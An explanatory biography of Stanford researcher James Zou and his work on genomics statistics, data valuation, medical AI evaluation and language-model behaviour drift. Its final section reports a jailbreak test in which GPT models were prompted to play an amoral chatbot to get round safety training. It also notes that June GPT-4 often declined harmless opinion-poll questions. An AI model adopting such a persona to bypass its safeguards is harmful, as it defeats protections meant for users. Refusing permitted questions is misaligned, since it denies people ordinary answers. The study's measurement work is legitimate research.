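# James Zou: career and research

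## Education, appointments and early research

James Zou is an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford University. He works on making machine learning (software that learns patterns from data) more reliable and on using it in biology and medicine. His research began with statistical methods for genomics and has since expanded to the value of training data, the behaviour of language models, and AI systems that do research themselves.

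### From Duke to Stanford

Zou graduated from Duke University in mathematics and physics in May 2007, after a semester of mathematics in Budapest. Zou then went to the University of Cambridge on a Gates scholarship and took Part III, a one-year advanced course in mathematics, earning a first-class certificate in June 2008. Zou's doctorate at Harvard was in applied mathematics, focusing on machine learning and computational biology, and Zou held a graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) during it.

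Sources differ on the date of Zou's doctorate. His own CV, from about 2021, lists December 2013. The profiles at Stanford Computer Science and the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute list 2014, and Harvard's library record for the thesis gives 25 February 2014. The December date fits his next job, a research fellowship from January to May 2014 at the Simons Institute, a centre for the theory of computing at the University of California, Berkeley.

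From July 2014 to June 2016 Zou was an independent postdoctoral fellow at Microsoft Research New England in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with a joint appointment at MIT. Stanford hired Zou in September 2016 as an assistant professor in its newly created biomedical data science department. Zou also holds courtesy appointments (secondary, usually unpaid, faculty titles) in computer science and electrical engineering. Explaining the choice of Stanford to The Stanford Daily, Zou cited an engineering department and a medical school that were "close both physically and intellectually". Zou taught a first course, on deep learning for genomics and medicine, with Anshul Kundaje, an assistant professor of genetics and computer science. Zou's first doctoral students, Abubakar Abid, Amirata Ghorbani, Ruishan Liu and Martin Zhang, started in 2017 and all came from electrical engineering. In November 2018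 Zou also became faculty director of Stanford AI for Health.

Zou's promotion to associate professor took effect on February 1, 2024, according to Stanford News' *Academic Council Professoriate appointments*, which lists it as "without limit of time", Stanford's term for tenure. Zou's home department, Stanford DBDS, confirmed the tenure in its own notice.

Zou's other long-standing affiliation is with the Biohub, a research organisation that is funded by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg and gives awards to university scientists. The Biohub named its first 47 investigators in February 2017, and Zou's appointment began that April. Stanford News (2017) reported that the awards ran for five years and were worth up to $1.5 million each. Zou, one of the junior investigators, planned to build deep learning models to predict a person's genetic risk from their DNA and to tell populations of cells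 apart by the gene activity of single cells. The Biohub required investigators to post their manuscripts openly before a journal published them.

Stanford's profiles list two Biohub awards for Zou. No official page dates the second, but it was probably made in 2022. CZ Biohub's *Chan Zuckerberg Biohub announces $86 million in new funding to Investigators* describes a second cohort of 86 scientists, including some from the first, who would each receive $1 million over five years starting March 1, 2022. Zou's first term would have ended at about that time. Neither this announcement nor the parallel one from Stanford News (2022) names Zou in its text, so the date is an inference.

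### The thesis and the problem of mixed cells

Zou's thesis, *Algorithms and Models for Genome Biology* (2014), contains six projects that combine new kinds of genomic experiment with new algorithms. Their subjects include how variations in the epigenome lead to disease and how a slime mould finds the shortest path. The Zou Group's website lists equally varied papers from those years. Zou was co-first author of a 2011 study of how the Epstein–Barr virus keeps infected cells growing, wrote about crowdsourcing with David Parkes and about probabilistic models with Ryan Adams, and helped with a study of red deer and birchwoods in the Scottish Highlands.

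The epigenome project best shows what Zou's kind of statistics is for. Epigenetic marks are chemical tags on DNA that influence which genes a cell uses without changing the genetic sequence. The most studied is methylation, which occurs mainly at places in the genome called CpG sites. An epigenome-wide association study measures methylation at many of these sites in people with and without a disease to find sites where the two groups differ.

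Each type of cell has its own methylation pattern, and a blood sample is a mixture of cell types. Suppose a site is methylated in 90% of type A cells and 10% of type B cells. If healthy people's blood is half A and half B, the site will measure 50%. If patients have 60% type A, perhaps because of inflammation, it will measure 58%. The site then appears linked to the disease, although methylation hasn't changed in any cell. This can happen at a large share of sites. Lowe and Rakyan (2014), in *Correcting for cell-type composition bias in epigenome-wide association studies*, cite work by Andrew Jaffe and Rafael Irizarry, who found that methylation at 63.5% of CpG sites varied between types of blood cell.

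Researchers can sort the cells before measuring them, but this is slow and expensive in a large study, and they often don't know which cell type to examine. Jaffe and Irizarry instead estimated each sample's mix of cell types using a reference set of sorted blood cells from six men. This works only for tissues that have such a reference. In 2014, Zou, Christoph Lippert, David Heckerman, Martin Aryee and Jennifer Listgarten published a method in *Nature Methods* that needs no reference and so applies to any tissue.

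They adapted FaST-LMM, a program geneticists used to search for disease genes. It fits a linear mixed model, a form of regression that accounts for background resemblance between samples when it tests each site. Two samples with a similar mix of cells will resemble each other at thousands of sites, so the model can account for the mix without anyone having to specify the cell types. A site counts as a finding if it differs between patients and healthy people by more than the background resemblance would predict.

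In rheumatoid arthritis data, the method gave results consistent with those of an earlier, reference-based analysis. In breast cancer data, it identified sites enriched for genes and pathways that biologists already connected with the disease. The arthritis comparison is the better test because it checks the method against an independent correction on the same disease. The breast cancer result is weaker than it looks because, as Lowe and Rakyan point out, the method's power depends on the disease affecting few sites, under 1% of those tested, and cancers alter many. When a disease changes the epigenome broadly, its effect becomes hard to distinguish from background variation, and the correction can remove both.

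Lowe and Rakyan also objected that the method handled only comparisons of cases with controls, so it could not relate methylation to a continuous trait, compare several conditions, or use the pairing in twin studies. They doubted that any such correction could solve the problem, since some real disease changes may well occur at the same sites that differ between cell types. Zou co-wrote two more *Nature Methods* papers on the problem with Elior Rahmani, Eran Halperin and others in 2016 and 2017.

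### How much bias comes from looking at the data first

Mixed cells in a sample can mislead an analyst, and so can looking through the data and then reporting whatever stands out. Standard statistical tests assume that the analyst chose the question before seeing the data, which is often untrue. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) gives a general limit on the error this practice can cause.

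Their set-up is simple. An analyst could report any one of m measurements from a dataset, φ₁ to φₘ. Each has a true value μᵢ, the average it would take over many fresh datasets of the same kind. After looking at the data, the analyst picks measurement number T. The bias is the average of φ_T − μ_T, or how far the reported figure tends to lie from its own true value. Even if every single measurement is right on average, the reported one need not be, because a measurement that luck has pushed upwards is more likely to catch the eye. Russo and Zou proved that

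|E[φ_T − μ_T]| ≤ σ√(2I).

Here σ is the standard deviation of a normal distribution whose tails are at least as heavy as those of each measurement's error. I is the mutual information between the choice T and the measured values, or how much one could learn about the values from knowing the choice. It is measured in nats, the counterpart of bits for natural logarithms. If the analyst fixes the choice in advance, or explores one half of the data and measures on an independent other half, I is zero, so the bias is too.

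Among the datasets in which the analyst picks measurement i, φᵢ follows a different distribution from its usual one. For noise of this kind, the average of φᵢ can shift by at most σ√(2D), where D is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one distribution departs from another. The average of D over all possible choices is no larger than I, and the inequality follows.

If the analyst chooses among 100 measurements, T can take only 100 values, so I is at most ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. The square root of twice that is just over 3, so the bias is at most about 3σ. In the worst case, the measurements are independent, every true value is zero, and the analyst reports the largest measurement. Each is equally likely to be the largest, so I is exactly ln 100. If the noise is normal, the largest is on average about 2.5σ above zero, so the bound is a fifth too high. Russo and Zou show that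 for this kind of selection the bound becomes exact as the number of measurements grows.

Because the bound grows with the square root of a logarithm, increasing the number of candidates from 100 to a million raises it only from 3σ to about 5.3σ. If each measurement is an average over n people, the bound shrinks by a factor of √n, so with 1,000 people, choosing among 100 averages adds at most a tenth of one person's σ. Reporting one of the ten largest values at random, instead of the largest, also lowers the bound, from 3σ to about 2.1σ.

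The quantity I depends on the data and on how the analyst uses them, so the result is more than a penalty for the number of things tried. Russo and Zou imagine two scientists, Alice and Bob, who are looking for a gene whose activity goes with weight loss. Alice settles on one measure of weight change in advance and reports the best of 2,000 genes. Bob first plots the average activity of all the genes to choose between three possible measures, then discards the less active half of the genes and picks the best of the rest. Bob could have ended up with any of 6,000 correlations, and counting them gives a ceiling on the bias of about 4.2σ, against 3.9σ for Alice. But the overall average should reveal little about the noise in any one correlation, and most of the risk of bias comes from the last step, which Alice takes too. If one gene tracks weight much better than the rest, both of them would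 pick it in nearly any dataset. The choice then hardly varies, so I is close to zero and there is little bias.

An analyst can seldom calculate I in practice, because doing so requires knowing the distribution behind the data and what the analyst would have done had the data come out differently. The bound also applies to the average over many datasets, so the error in a single report can exceed it. Russo and Zou do not offer a way to correct a published figure. Their theorem is more useful for comparing kinds of peeking by how much bias they can introduce. Other computer scientists had taken a stricter approach, differential privacy, in which the analyst sees only answers with random noise added. This protects even against an analyst who sets out to overfit, but only if everyone agrees to use the data this way.

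### Gender in word embeddings

Zou's other notable paper from his Microsoft years dealt with a bias already present in the data, in this case ordinary news text. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers, learned from the words that appear near it. Words with related meanings get similar lists, and the differences between lists capture relationships. The difference between "king" and "man", for example, is roughly the same as the difference between "queen" and "woman", so a program can solve analogies by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a popular embedding trained on Google News articles and found that the same arithmetic produced the analogy in their title. Zou was the third of the five authors.

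To find out how common this was, they used the embedding to generate 150 analogies for the pair "she" and "he" and showed each one to ten American crowd workers. At least half of the workers rated 72 of the analogies as appropriate, such as queen and king, and 29 (19%) as gender stereotypes, such as nurse and surgeon.

Zou and his coauthors then looked for gender in the geometry by taking ten pairs of words, including she–he, woman–man, daughter–son and Mary–John, and subtracting one word's list of numbers from the other's. The ten differences were not identical, since "man" is also a verb and a word for humanity, but a single direction, g, accounted for most of the variation among them. They measured the gender content of any other word by its overlap with g, which is how far the word leans towards "she" or "he".

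Removing the bias takes two more steps. The first, neutralising, applies to words that ought to have no gender, such as "nurse" or "babysit". From the list of numbers w for such a word one subtracts the part that lies along g, and rescales the rest to length one:

w → (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

The second step, equalising, applies to pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". It gives both words the same numbers except on gender, where they sit at equal distances on opposite sides of the middle. After both steps, "babysit" is exactly as close to "grandmother" as to "grandfather", and the authors prove that this holds for every neutral word and every equalised pair. However, English speakers can "grandfather" an old building into a new regulation but cannot "grandmother" it, and equalising erases that distinction. The authors therefore offer a softer version, which corrects less but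 stays closer to the original embedding.

Bolukbasi and colleagues reported that crowd workers found significantly less bias after the correction, while the embedding still did well on standard tests. The correction also affected words that have no direct link to "he" or "she". Before it, the five occupations that leaned most towards "softball" and away from "football" were pitcher, bookkeeper, receptionist, registered nurse and waitress. Afterwards, infielder, major leaguer and investigator had replaced receptionist, registered nurse and waitress.

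Three years later, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) showed in *Lipstick on a Pig* that the correction had little effect beyond the direction g, although the previous result had suggested a wider one. They took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words of the original embedding, leaving out words like "mother" that have a gender by definition, and used a standard algorithm to sort the corrected versions into two groups. The groups matched the original gender leanings with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the correction and 50% for guessing. In a second test, they trained a classifier on 1,000 corrected words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Its accuracy was 88.88%, down from 98.25% before the correction.

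This is because the correction moves all the neutral words in much the same way, so most of the distances between them are unchanged. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that learns from such an embedding can pick up the stereotype from these neighbouring words. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of software that screens job applications and learns to favour men from stereotyped cues, without using an explicitly gendered word. They did not build such a system, so their experiments show that the information is still available in the embedding but do not measure how much harm it would do.

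Bolukbasi and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They used the term "indirect bias" for associations between neutral words that come from gender, and gave a formula to measure it. But the formula also relies on g. It measures how much of the similarity between two words disappears when g is removed, and treats the rest as legitimate. Words that cluster because of gender, but not along g, therefore count as unbiased. Gonen and Goldberg thus object more to the definition than to the algorithm, which they call a perfect solution to the narrower problem of removing g. They also credit the 2016 paper with bringing the subject to the field's attention. However, its abstract's claim that applications could use the corrected embeddings without amplifying gender bias does not hold.

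### Awards

Apart from the Biohub money, Zou's first awards as a professor were a Google Faculty Award and a Tencent AI Award, both in 2018. Stanford Medicine also lists undated faculty awards from Amazon, Adobe and Apple. In 2020 Zou received an NSF CAREER award, for early-career faculty who combine research with teaching. In 2021 he received a Sloan Research Fellowship, for promising early-career scientists. The Sloan Foundation's *Alfred P. Sloan Research Fellowship for James Zou* lists the amount as $75,000 and the field as computational and evolutionary molecular biology.

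The 2022 Top 10 Clinical Research Achievement Award went to a study that introduced Trial Pathfinder, a program for testing the entry rules of cancer trials. The Clinical Research Forum, a nonprofit in Washington, chose its ten winners from 70 nominated studies published in 2021. Miessler (2022), in *Clinical Research Forum Names Top 10 Research Efforts of 2021*, reported that the forum chose the study because the method could make trials more inclusive, safe and efficient, and because the drug companies Roche and Genentech were already using it to design their trials. In an interview about the award, *A conversation with James Zou, PhD, Assistant Professor of Biomedical Data Science*, Siranosian (2022) asked Zou for advice for computer scientists who want to work on clinical questions. Zou recommended finding good clinical partners from the very beginning. Zou had not considered working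 on entry rules until the problem came up in talks with such partners.

In 2025 Zou received the Overton Prize from the International Society for Computational Biology (ISCB), which awards it each year to one early- or mid-career scientist for a significant contribution to the field. ISCB's *Overton Prize* page lists David Baker (2002) and Aviv Regev (2008) among past winners. Unlike the award for Trial Pathfinder, the prize recognises a whole body of work, including teaching and service. In *James Zou wins Overton Prize*, Notaro (2025) quotes Zou as calling it "surreal to follow the footsteps of my intellectual heroes".

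## Data valuation and medical AI, 2016 to 2023

Training data for a medical model usually comes from many patients and several hospitals. Some of it helps the model much more than the rest, and some makes it worse. Data valuation means measuring how much each training example contributes to a model's performance. Zou and the doctoral student Amirata Ghorbani developed one of its standard methods, Data Shapley, in Zou's lab. In the same years, the lab also built medical software and studied how well such software was being tested.

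### Data Shapley

*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) starts from a performance score, V(S), which is how well a model performs when trained only on a subset S of the training data, measured for instance by accuracy on a separate test set. The leave-one-out method, the obvious way to value an example, measures how far the score falls when that example is removed from the full dataset. It fails when examples overlap.

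Suppose a training set has three examples, A, B and C, and A and B are duplicates. Compared with no training data, A or B alone raises accuracy by 20 points and C alone by 10. A and B together still raise it by 20, while C with either or both of them raises it by 40. Removing just A or just B from the full set changes nothing, because its duplicate remains. Leave-one-out therefore values A and B at zero and C at 20, although removing both A and B would reduce the gain from 40 points to 10.

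Data Shapley looks instead at an example's marginal contribution, V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S), for every subset S that example i could join. One way to picture this is to add the examples one at a time, in every possible order, and average each example's gain. Three examples have six orders:

| Order of adding | Gain from A | Gain from B | Gain from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 0 | 20 |
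| B, A, C | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| C, A, B | 30 | 0 | 10 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 11.7 | 11.7 | 16.7 |

The duplicates now share the credit for what they bring. For a dataset of n examples, the value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) × Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / (n−1 choose |S|),

where the sum runs over every subset S that leaves i out. The term "n−1 choose |S|" is the number of such subsets with the same size as S. Dividing by it gives small and large subsets the same total weight.

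The formula comes from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a fair way to divide a team's winnings. Ghorbani and Zou list three conditions for fairness. An example that never changes the score gets zero. Two examples that always make the same difference get the same value. And if the score is a sum of separate scores, such as one for each test case, an example's value is the sum of its values for those separate scores.

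Leave-one-out also meets all three conditions, so their statement that only this formula does, up to a constant, is not quite right. Later papers list a fourth condition, which leave-one-out fails: the values must add up to the whole gain. In the example, Data Shapley's values add up to 40 and leave-one-out's to only 20. Zou and Yongchan Kwon deliberately dropped the fourth condition in Beta Shapley, a 2022 variant that can give some subset sizes more weight than others.

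An exact calculation requires V for every subset, and computing each V requires training a model. A dataset of 1,000 examples has more than 10³⁰⁰ subsets, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the average by sampling. They shuffle the data, add the examples one at a time, retrain after each one and record the gain. They repeat this with new shuffles until the averages settle. Late additions usually change the score little, so they stop partway through a shuffle once the difference between the current score and the full-data score is within the test set's noise, and count the remaining gains as zero. On artificial datasets of 4 to 14 examples, small enough for an exact calculation, the estimates had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the true values.

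One of their experiments deliberately used poor data. They searched Google for images of seven kinds of skin lesion and kept 165 of each, or 1,155 in all, expecting many to be irrelevant or mislabelled. They then valued each image by how much it helped a model classify 400 expert-labelled photographs taken with a dermatoscope, a skin microscope. After they deleted the images with negative values and gave more weight to the most valuable ones, accuracy on a separate set of 400 expert-labelled photographs rose from 29.6% to 37.8%. Guessing would score about 14%. However, the method needed 400 expert-labelled photographs to value the images, and a developer who has those could also train on them.

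### Cost, context and choosing data

A Data Shapley value can change with the model, the score or the dataset. Ghorbani and Zou valued the data from 22 British health centres for predicting ten cancers with three types of model. The rankings of the centres under logistic regression and under a nearest-neighbour model had an average correlation of only 0.32, and for one cancer the correlation was negative. This variation matters for paying people for their data, the idea that first motivated the work. Ghorbani and Zou did not propose paying people exactly what the formula gives, and thought the method more useful for the insight it provides. *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation* (2020), by Ghorbani, Michael Kim and Zou, made an example's value depend less on the other examples in the dataset by averaging it over many datasets drawn from the same source.

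A more damaging result concerns the most natural use of Data Shapley values, which is to keep the highest-valued data and drop the rest. *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Zou co-authored, proved that without assumptions about how the score behaves, no rule that uses only these values is guaranteed to beat guessing at telling which of two datasets is better.

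Data Shapley can assign identical values in very different situations. For example, suppose there are three sources of data and a test set with three equal parts. In one case, each source covers a different part, so any two sources give an accuracy of two thirds. In the other, sources 1 and 2 both cover the first two parts and source 3 covers the last. Data Shapley gives every source a value of one third in both cases. A buyer who can afford two sources can choose any pair in the first case, but needs to include source 3 in the second to get everything right.

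The proof is about the worst case, and the method can do better on real data. Wang and colleagues also showed that it picks the best subset when the data divides into good and bad examples and swapping a bad one for a good one never lowers performance. Their experiments fit this. On clean data, the highest-valued points did about as well as an average random subset, and clearly worse than the best of 50,000 random subsets. When the researchers flipped a large share of the labels, the highest-valued points matched or beat that best subset. The Google images of 2019 were close to the favourable case, so the improvement there is little evidence of how well the method chooses among data that is already good.

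In *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026) attribute Data Shapley's problems in data selection to its use of a single overall score for each training example. Two examples can have equal scores while helping with quite different test cases, and selecting the highest-scoring examples can yield near-copies or examples from only one class. Their method, NASH, computes a separate value for each test case and combines these values so that an example counts for less when it helps with cases the selection already covers. The supporting theory assumes that a training example that helps with a test case never hurts performance on that case when combined with different training examples. They found this to be mostly true in practice.

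The other obstacle was computation, since retraining a large language model thousands of times is impractical. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) avoids retraining. A model learns in many small steps, each of which adjusts its parameters using a batch of examples. At each step, an example gains credit in proportion to how much its contribution to the adjustment lowers the error on the test data, and loses credit if it raises the error. The example's value is its total credit over the whole run. In a pilot on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, about 16% of a curated training corpus had negative value, and removing it made training faster and the model better. Unlike the original method, this one values data for one particular run rather than for the training procedure in general.

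*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that the method also needs its test data before training begins. The original version worked only with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training algorithm. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) extends it to Adam, a widely used alternative. According to *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026), a survey, the Shapley value remains the formal definition of data value in conventional machine learning, while work on language models has moved to approximations that need less computation and to substitutes that need no training. One substitute is to ask a language model to estimate an example's value. The title of *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts* (2026) suggests that researchers are still studying the dependence on the test set.

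### Trial Pathfinder

Zou's lab also applied the Shapley value to the entry rules of cancer trials. These trials often exclude patients because of laboratory results or other illnesses. The exclusions protect people, but they slow recruitment and leave doctors unsure whether the results apply to their own patients. Ruishan Liu, another of Zou's first doctoral students, led the 2021 study that introduced the program Trial Pathfinder. Zou's department, DBDS, credits the program to Zou and the statistician Ying Lu.

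The program re-enacts a finished trial using ordinary health records. It finds patients who received either of the treatments the trial compared, applies the trial's entry rules, adjusts for differences between the two groups and compares their survival. It then repeats the process with some rules removed. Each rule gets a Shapley value, which is its average effect on the hazard ratio over different combinations of the other rules. The hazard ratio is the death rate on the new treatment divided by the rate on the comparison treatment, so a lower ratio means a larger benefit.

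Liu, Zou and their colleagues analyzed records of 61,094 people with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer. Many common trial eligibility rules, including several based on laboratory values, barely affected the hazard ratio. When the researchers used the data to loosen the rules, the number of eligible patients more than doubled on average, and the hazard ratio fell by an average of 0.05. So the excluded patients appeared to benefit at least as much as those who had qualified.

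However, doctors had decided who received which drug, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for those decisions. A patient who got the drug despite failing the entry rules probably had a doctor who expected them to tolerate it. The study is good evidence that looser rules are worth testing in real trials, but weaker evidence for the exact size of the benefit.

### Gradio

The doctoral student Abubakar Abid is best known for Gradio, software he developed with Zou and others. In 2019, a doctor who wanted to try a colleague's model generally had to install it and write code. With Gradio, a researcher can build a simple web page for the model with a few lines of Python, and the doctor can open a link, upload an image and see the model's answer. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, bought Gradio in 2021. According to a biography of Zou from the drug company Amgen, more than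 a million developers use Gradio.

Abid also studied bias, the concern of Zou's word-embedding paper, in large language models. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) lists *Large Language Models Associate Muslims with Violence*, a 2021 paper by Abid, Maheen Farooqi and Zou whose title states its finding.

### EchoNet

The lab's most thoroughly tested medical model estimates the left ventricular ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main pumping chamber pushes out with each beat. Doctors use this fraction to decide, for example, who needs an implanted defibrillator. A sonographer usually measures it by tracing the chamber's outline by hand on an ultrasound video. Guidelines recommend repeating the measurement over several beats, but busy clinics rarely do.

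David Ouyang, then a postdoctoral fellow with Zou, and Bryan He, a computer science student in the lab, developed a model that traces the chamber in every frame. AuntMinnie's *AI bests sonographers for assessment of cardiac function* reports that the first version, EchoNet-Dynamic, was trained on more than 10,000 Stanford videos and had an average error of 4.1 to 6 percentage points. This error was measured on stored videos. According to Stanford HAI's *Proving AI in the Clinic*, Zou was concerned that some doctors might defer to an AI while others might compete with it, so a proper test needed "a human in the loop".

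The team ran that test at Cedars-Sinai, the Los Angeles hospital where Ouyang had become a cardiologist. They randomly assigned each of 3,495 ultrasound studies from 2019 to a first reading by the AI or by one of 25 sonographers. A cardiologist then reviewed the reading without knowing its source, and could correct it. The model had been trained on 144,184 Stanford videos and none from Cedars-Sinai.

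| Outcome | AI first | Sonographer first |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist changed the first reading by more than 5 points | 16.8% | 27.2% |
| Average gap between the final reading and an earlier cardiologist's reading | 6.29 points | 7.23 points |
| Correction moved the patient across the 35% line for considering a defibrillator | 1.3% | 3.1% |
| Cardiologist's median time per study | 54 seconds | 64 seconds |

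The blinding worked well. Cardiologists guessed the source correctly for 32% of the studies and wrongly for 24%, and could not tell for the rest. The AI also saved sonographers a median of about two minutes per study.

The trial's main outcome, in the first row of the table, shows the largest difference but is not the best measure of accuracy. In both groups the final reading was much closer to the first reading than to the earlier cardiologist's, which suggests that reviewers anchor on the first reading they see. Comparing the final reading with the earlier cardiologist's avoids most of this problem, and by that measure the AI's advantage is about one point. The trial also took place in a single hospital, used old scans and did not track patient outcomes.

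Outside reactions to the study were favourable. Patricia Pellikka, a cardiologist at the Mayo Clinic, called it "exciting" (Medical Xpress, 2023). The French cardiologist Florian Zores thought it was well conducted but saw less use for the technology in France, where cardiologists make the first assessment themselves.

In April 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared InVision Precision LVEF, a program from InVision Medical Technology Corporation. Zou's biographies almost certainly refer to this clearance when they describe EchoNet as FDA-cleared, since FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2024) lists Ouyang as the applicant's contact. The randomised trial seems to have contributed little to the clearance, as neither it nor EchoNet appears in the FDA's public summary (2024). The company relied on a retrospective study at several centres, in which the program's typical error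 was about 6 percentage points, and on showing that the program was "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA (2025) has since cleared a second InVision program, for cardiac amyloid, a build-up of misfolded protein in the heart.

### How much testing medical AI gets

Three years before that clearance, Zou and Ouyang had criticised reliance on retrospective studies, which use data from before a device went into service. In 2021, with the doctoral students Eric Wu and Kevin Wu, the law professor Daniel Ho and Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist and postdoctoral fellow in Zou's lab, they reviewed the public summaries of all 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved from 2015 to 2020. *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives the main counts. Of the 130 devices, 126 had only retrospective tests, and none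 of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study. For 93 devices there was no public information on whether the company had tested at more than one site, and for 59 there was no sample size. Only 17 had results for groups such as women or ethnic minorities.

A company may have run tests that its public summary doesn't mention. To show why the missing information matters, the team trained three models to detect collapsed lungs, each on chest X-rays from a different hospital, and tested each model on patients at the other two. Accuracy dropped substantially at the new hospitals, as measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. On patients in Boston, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, but 0.043 and 0.109 for the models trained elsewhere. A company that tested its model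 only at the hospital where it was trained would have missed the drop in accuracy and the wider racial gaps.

The team recommended testing devices at several sites, running prospective studies that compare them with ordinary care, and monitoring them after they go on sale. Zou, whose lab was developing such products, said in Stanford HAI's *Are Medical AI Devices Evaluated Appropriately?* (2021) that "we don't want things to be overregulated" but that high-risk uses needed rigorous evaluation.

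Daneshjou then led a study of the same weakness in dermatology, published with Zou and other colleagues in 2022. They collected 656 images from 570 Stanford patients, with similar numbers for light, medium and dark skin, and a biopsy had confirmed every diagnosis. Three existing models had an AUC 27% to 36% lower on these images than in their original tests, and they did especially poorly on dark skin and uncommon diseases. Dermatologists who judged the images by eye also did worse on dark skin, which suggests one cause of the models' errors, because many training sets use labels that dermatologists assigned from photographs. Further training on the new images closed the gap between light and dark skin, so the fault lay largely in the training data and developers could fix it.

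Evaluation has improved only a little since. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites a review of 903 AI devices that the FDA had approved by August 2024. Only 8% of the studies behind them were prospective and 2% were randomised, while 24% of the devices had no clinical performance study. In the 2021 review, 4 of 130 devices, or 3%, had a prospective study, but that review counted devices rather than studies, so the apparent rise is uncertain. Devices without clinical validation were 2.8 times as likely to face a recall.

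Better accuracy studies would still not show whether patients benefit. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device on the US market by December 2025. They could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as survival or serious illness. They probably undercounted trials, because they found registrations through links in the FDA's records, a method that could easily miss the EchoNet trial. Counting that trial would not have added to the three, because its main outcome was how often cardiologists changed a reading.

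The FDA has meanwhile asked for advice on regulating devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images instead of a single measurement. Stanford HAI published a response in October 2026 that Daneshjou co-wrote.

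## Studies of how language models behave, 2023 to 2026

In their 2021 review of medical AI devices, Zou and colleagues recommended monitoring the devices after they go on sale. Large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, need monitoring even more because their developers can change them at any time without explaining what changed. From 2023, Zou's group tested how LLMs behave, how they affect scientific writing, and what happens when developers train them to persuade.

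### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) looked for behaviour drift, a change over time in how a model offered under one name answers the same questions. They put the same questions to dated copies of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from March and June 2023, which were available from ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI. The first version of the paper, from July 2023, used 500 questions about whether a number was prime, 100 sensitive questions that a model should decline, 50 easy problems from the programming site LeetCode, and 467 visual puzzles.

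| Measure | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about prime numbers | 97.6% | 2.4% | 7.4% | 86.8% |
| Sensitive questions answered | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Same questions, with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Programs LeetCode accepted as written | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |

The jailbreak was a prompt to play an amoral chatbot, designed to get round the model's safety training. Both models improved by about two percentage points on the visual puzzles, GPT-4 to 27.4% and GPT-3.5 to 12.2%.

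Many ChatGPT users already suspected that the product was getting worse, and they took the prime-number result as proof. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued that the result did not prove this. They distinguish a model's capability, what it can do, from its behaviour, what it does in response to a particular prompt. Capabilities come mostly from a long and expensive first stage of training. Developers then use fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples, to adjust behaviour cheaply and often.

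All 500 numbers in the test were prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had almost always answered "prime" in March and almost always "composite" in June. GPT-3.5 had switched the other way. In most cases neither model did the arithmetic, and they typically listed the possible factors and then stated that none divided the number.

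The code result also had a simple explanation. By June the models were putting formatting marks around their programs. A chat window can display these marks as a code box, but they stop the program from running. Chen and colleagues had asked for code only and sent each answer straight to LeetCode, so a correct program with these marks counted as a failure.

The researchers revised both tests by October 2023. With composite numbers included, GPT-4's accuracy still fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time. The new composites included easy ones such as 4,323, which is divisible by 3, while Narayanan and Kapoor had left out every number with a factor below 30. That may be why the March model did better here than in their test. The decline on code disappeared once the researchers removed the formatting marks, with GPT-4's programs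 passing 52% of the time in March and 70% in June.

The revised paper argues instead that GPT-4 had become worse at following instructions. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on one counting task from 27% to 83.6% in March, but only from 32% to 35.2% in June. GPT-4 also answered 97.6% of opinion-poll questions in March but 22.1% in June, when it often replied that an AI has no personal opinions. Some of the new tests were again very strict. GPT-4's success at answering "yes or no" inside square brackets fell from 99.5% to 0.5% because the June model, though it used the brackets, capitalised the first letter.

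The study still supports the finding that a model's behaviour can change sharply in three months. The best evidence is the lesser-known result that GPT-3.5 changed 27% of its poll answers between March and June, whereas asking the same version twice changed only 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. The study does not show that GPT-4 lost any ability, and Zaharia confirmed that the authors were not accusing OpenAI of degrading it on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed that drift is a problem for anyone who builds software on these models, because a prompt that worked last month may stop working.

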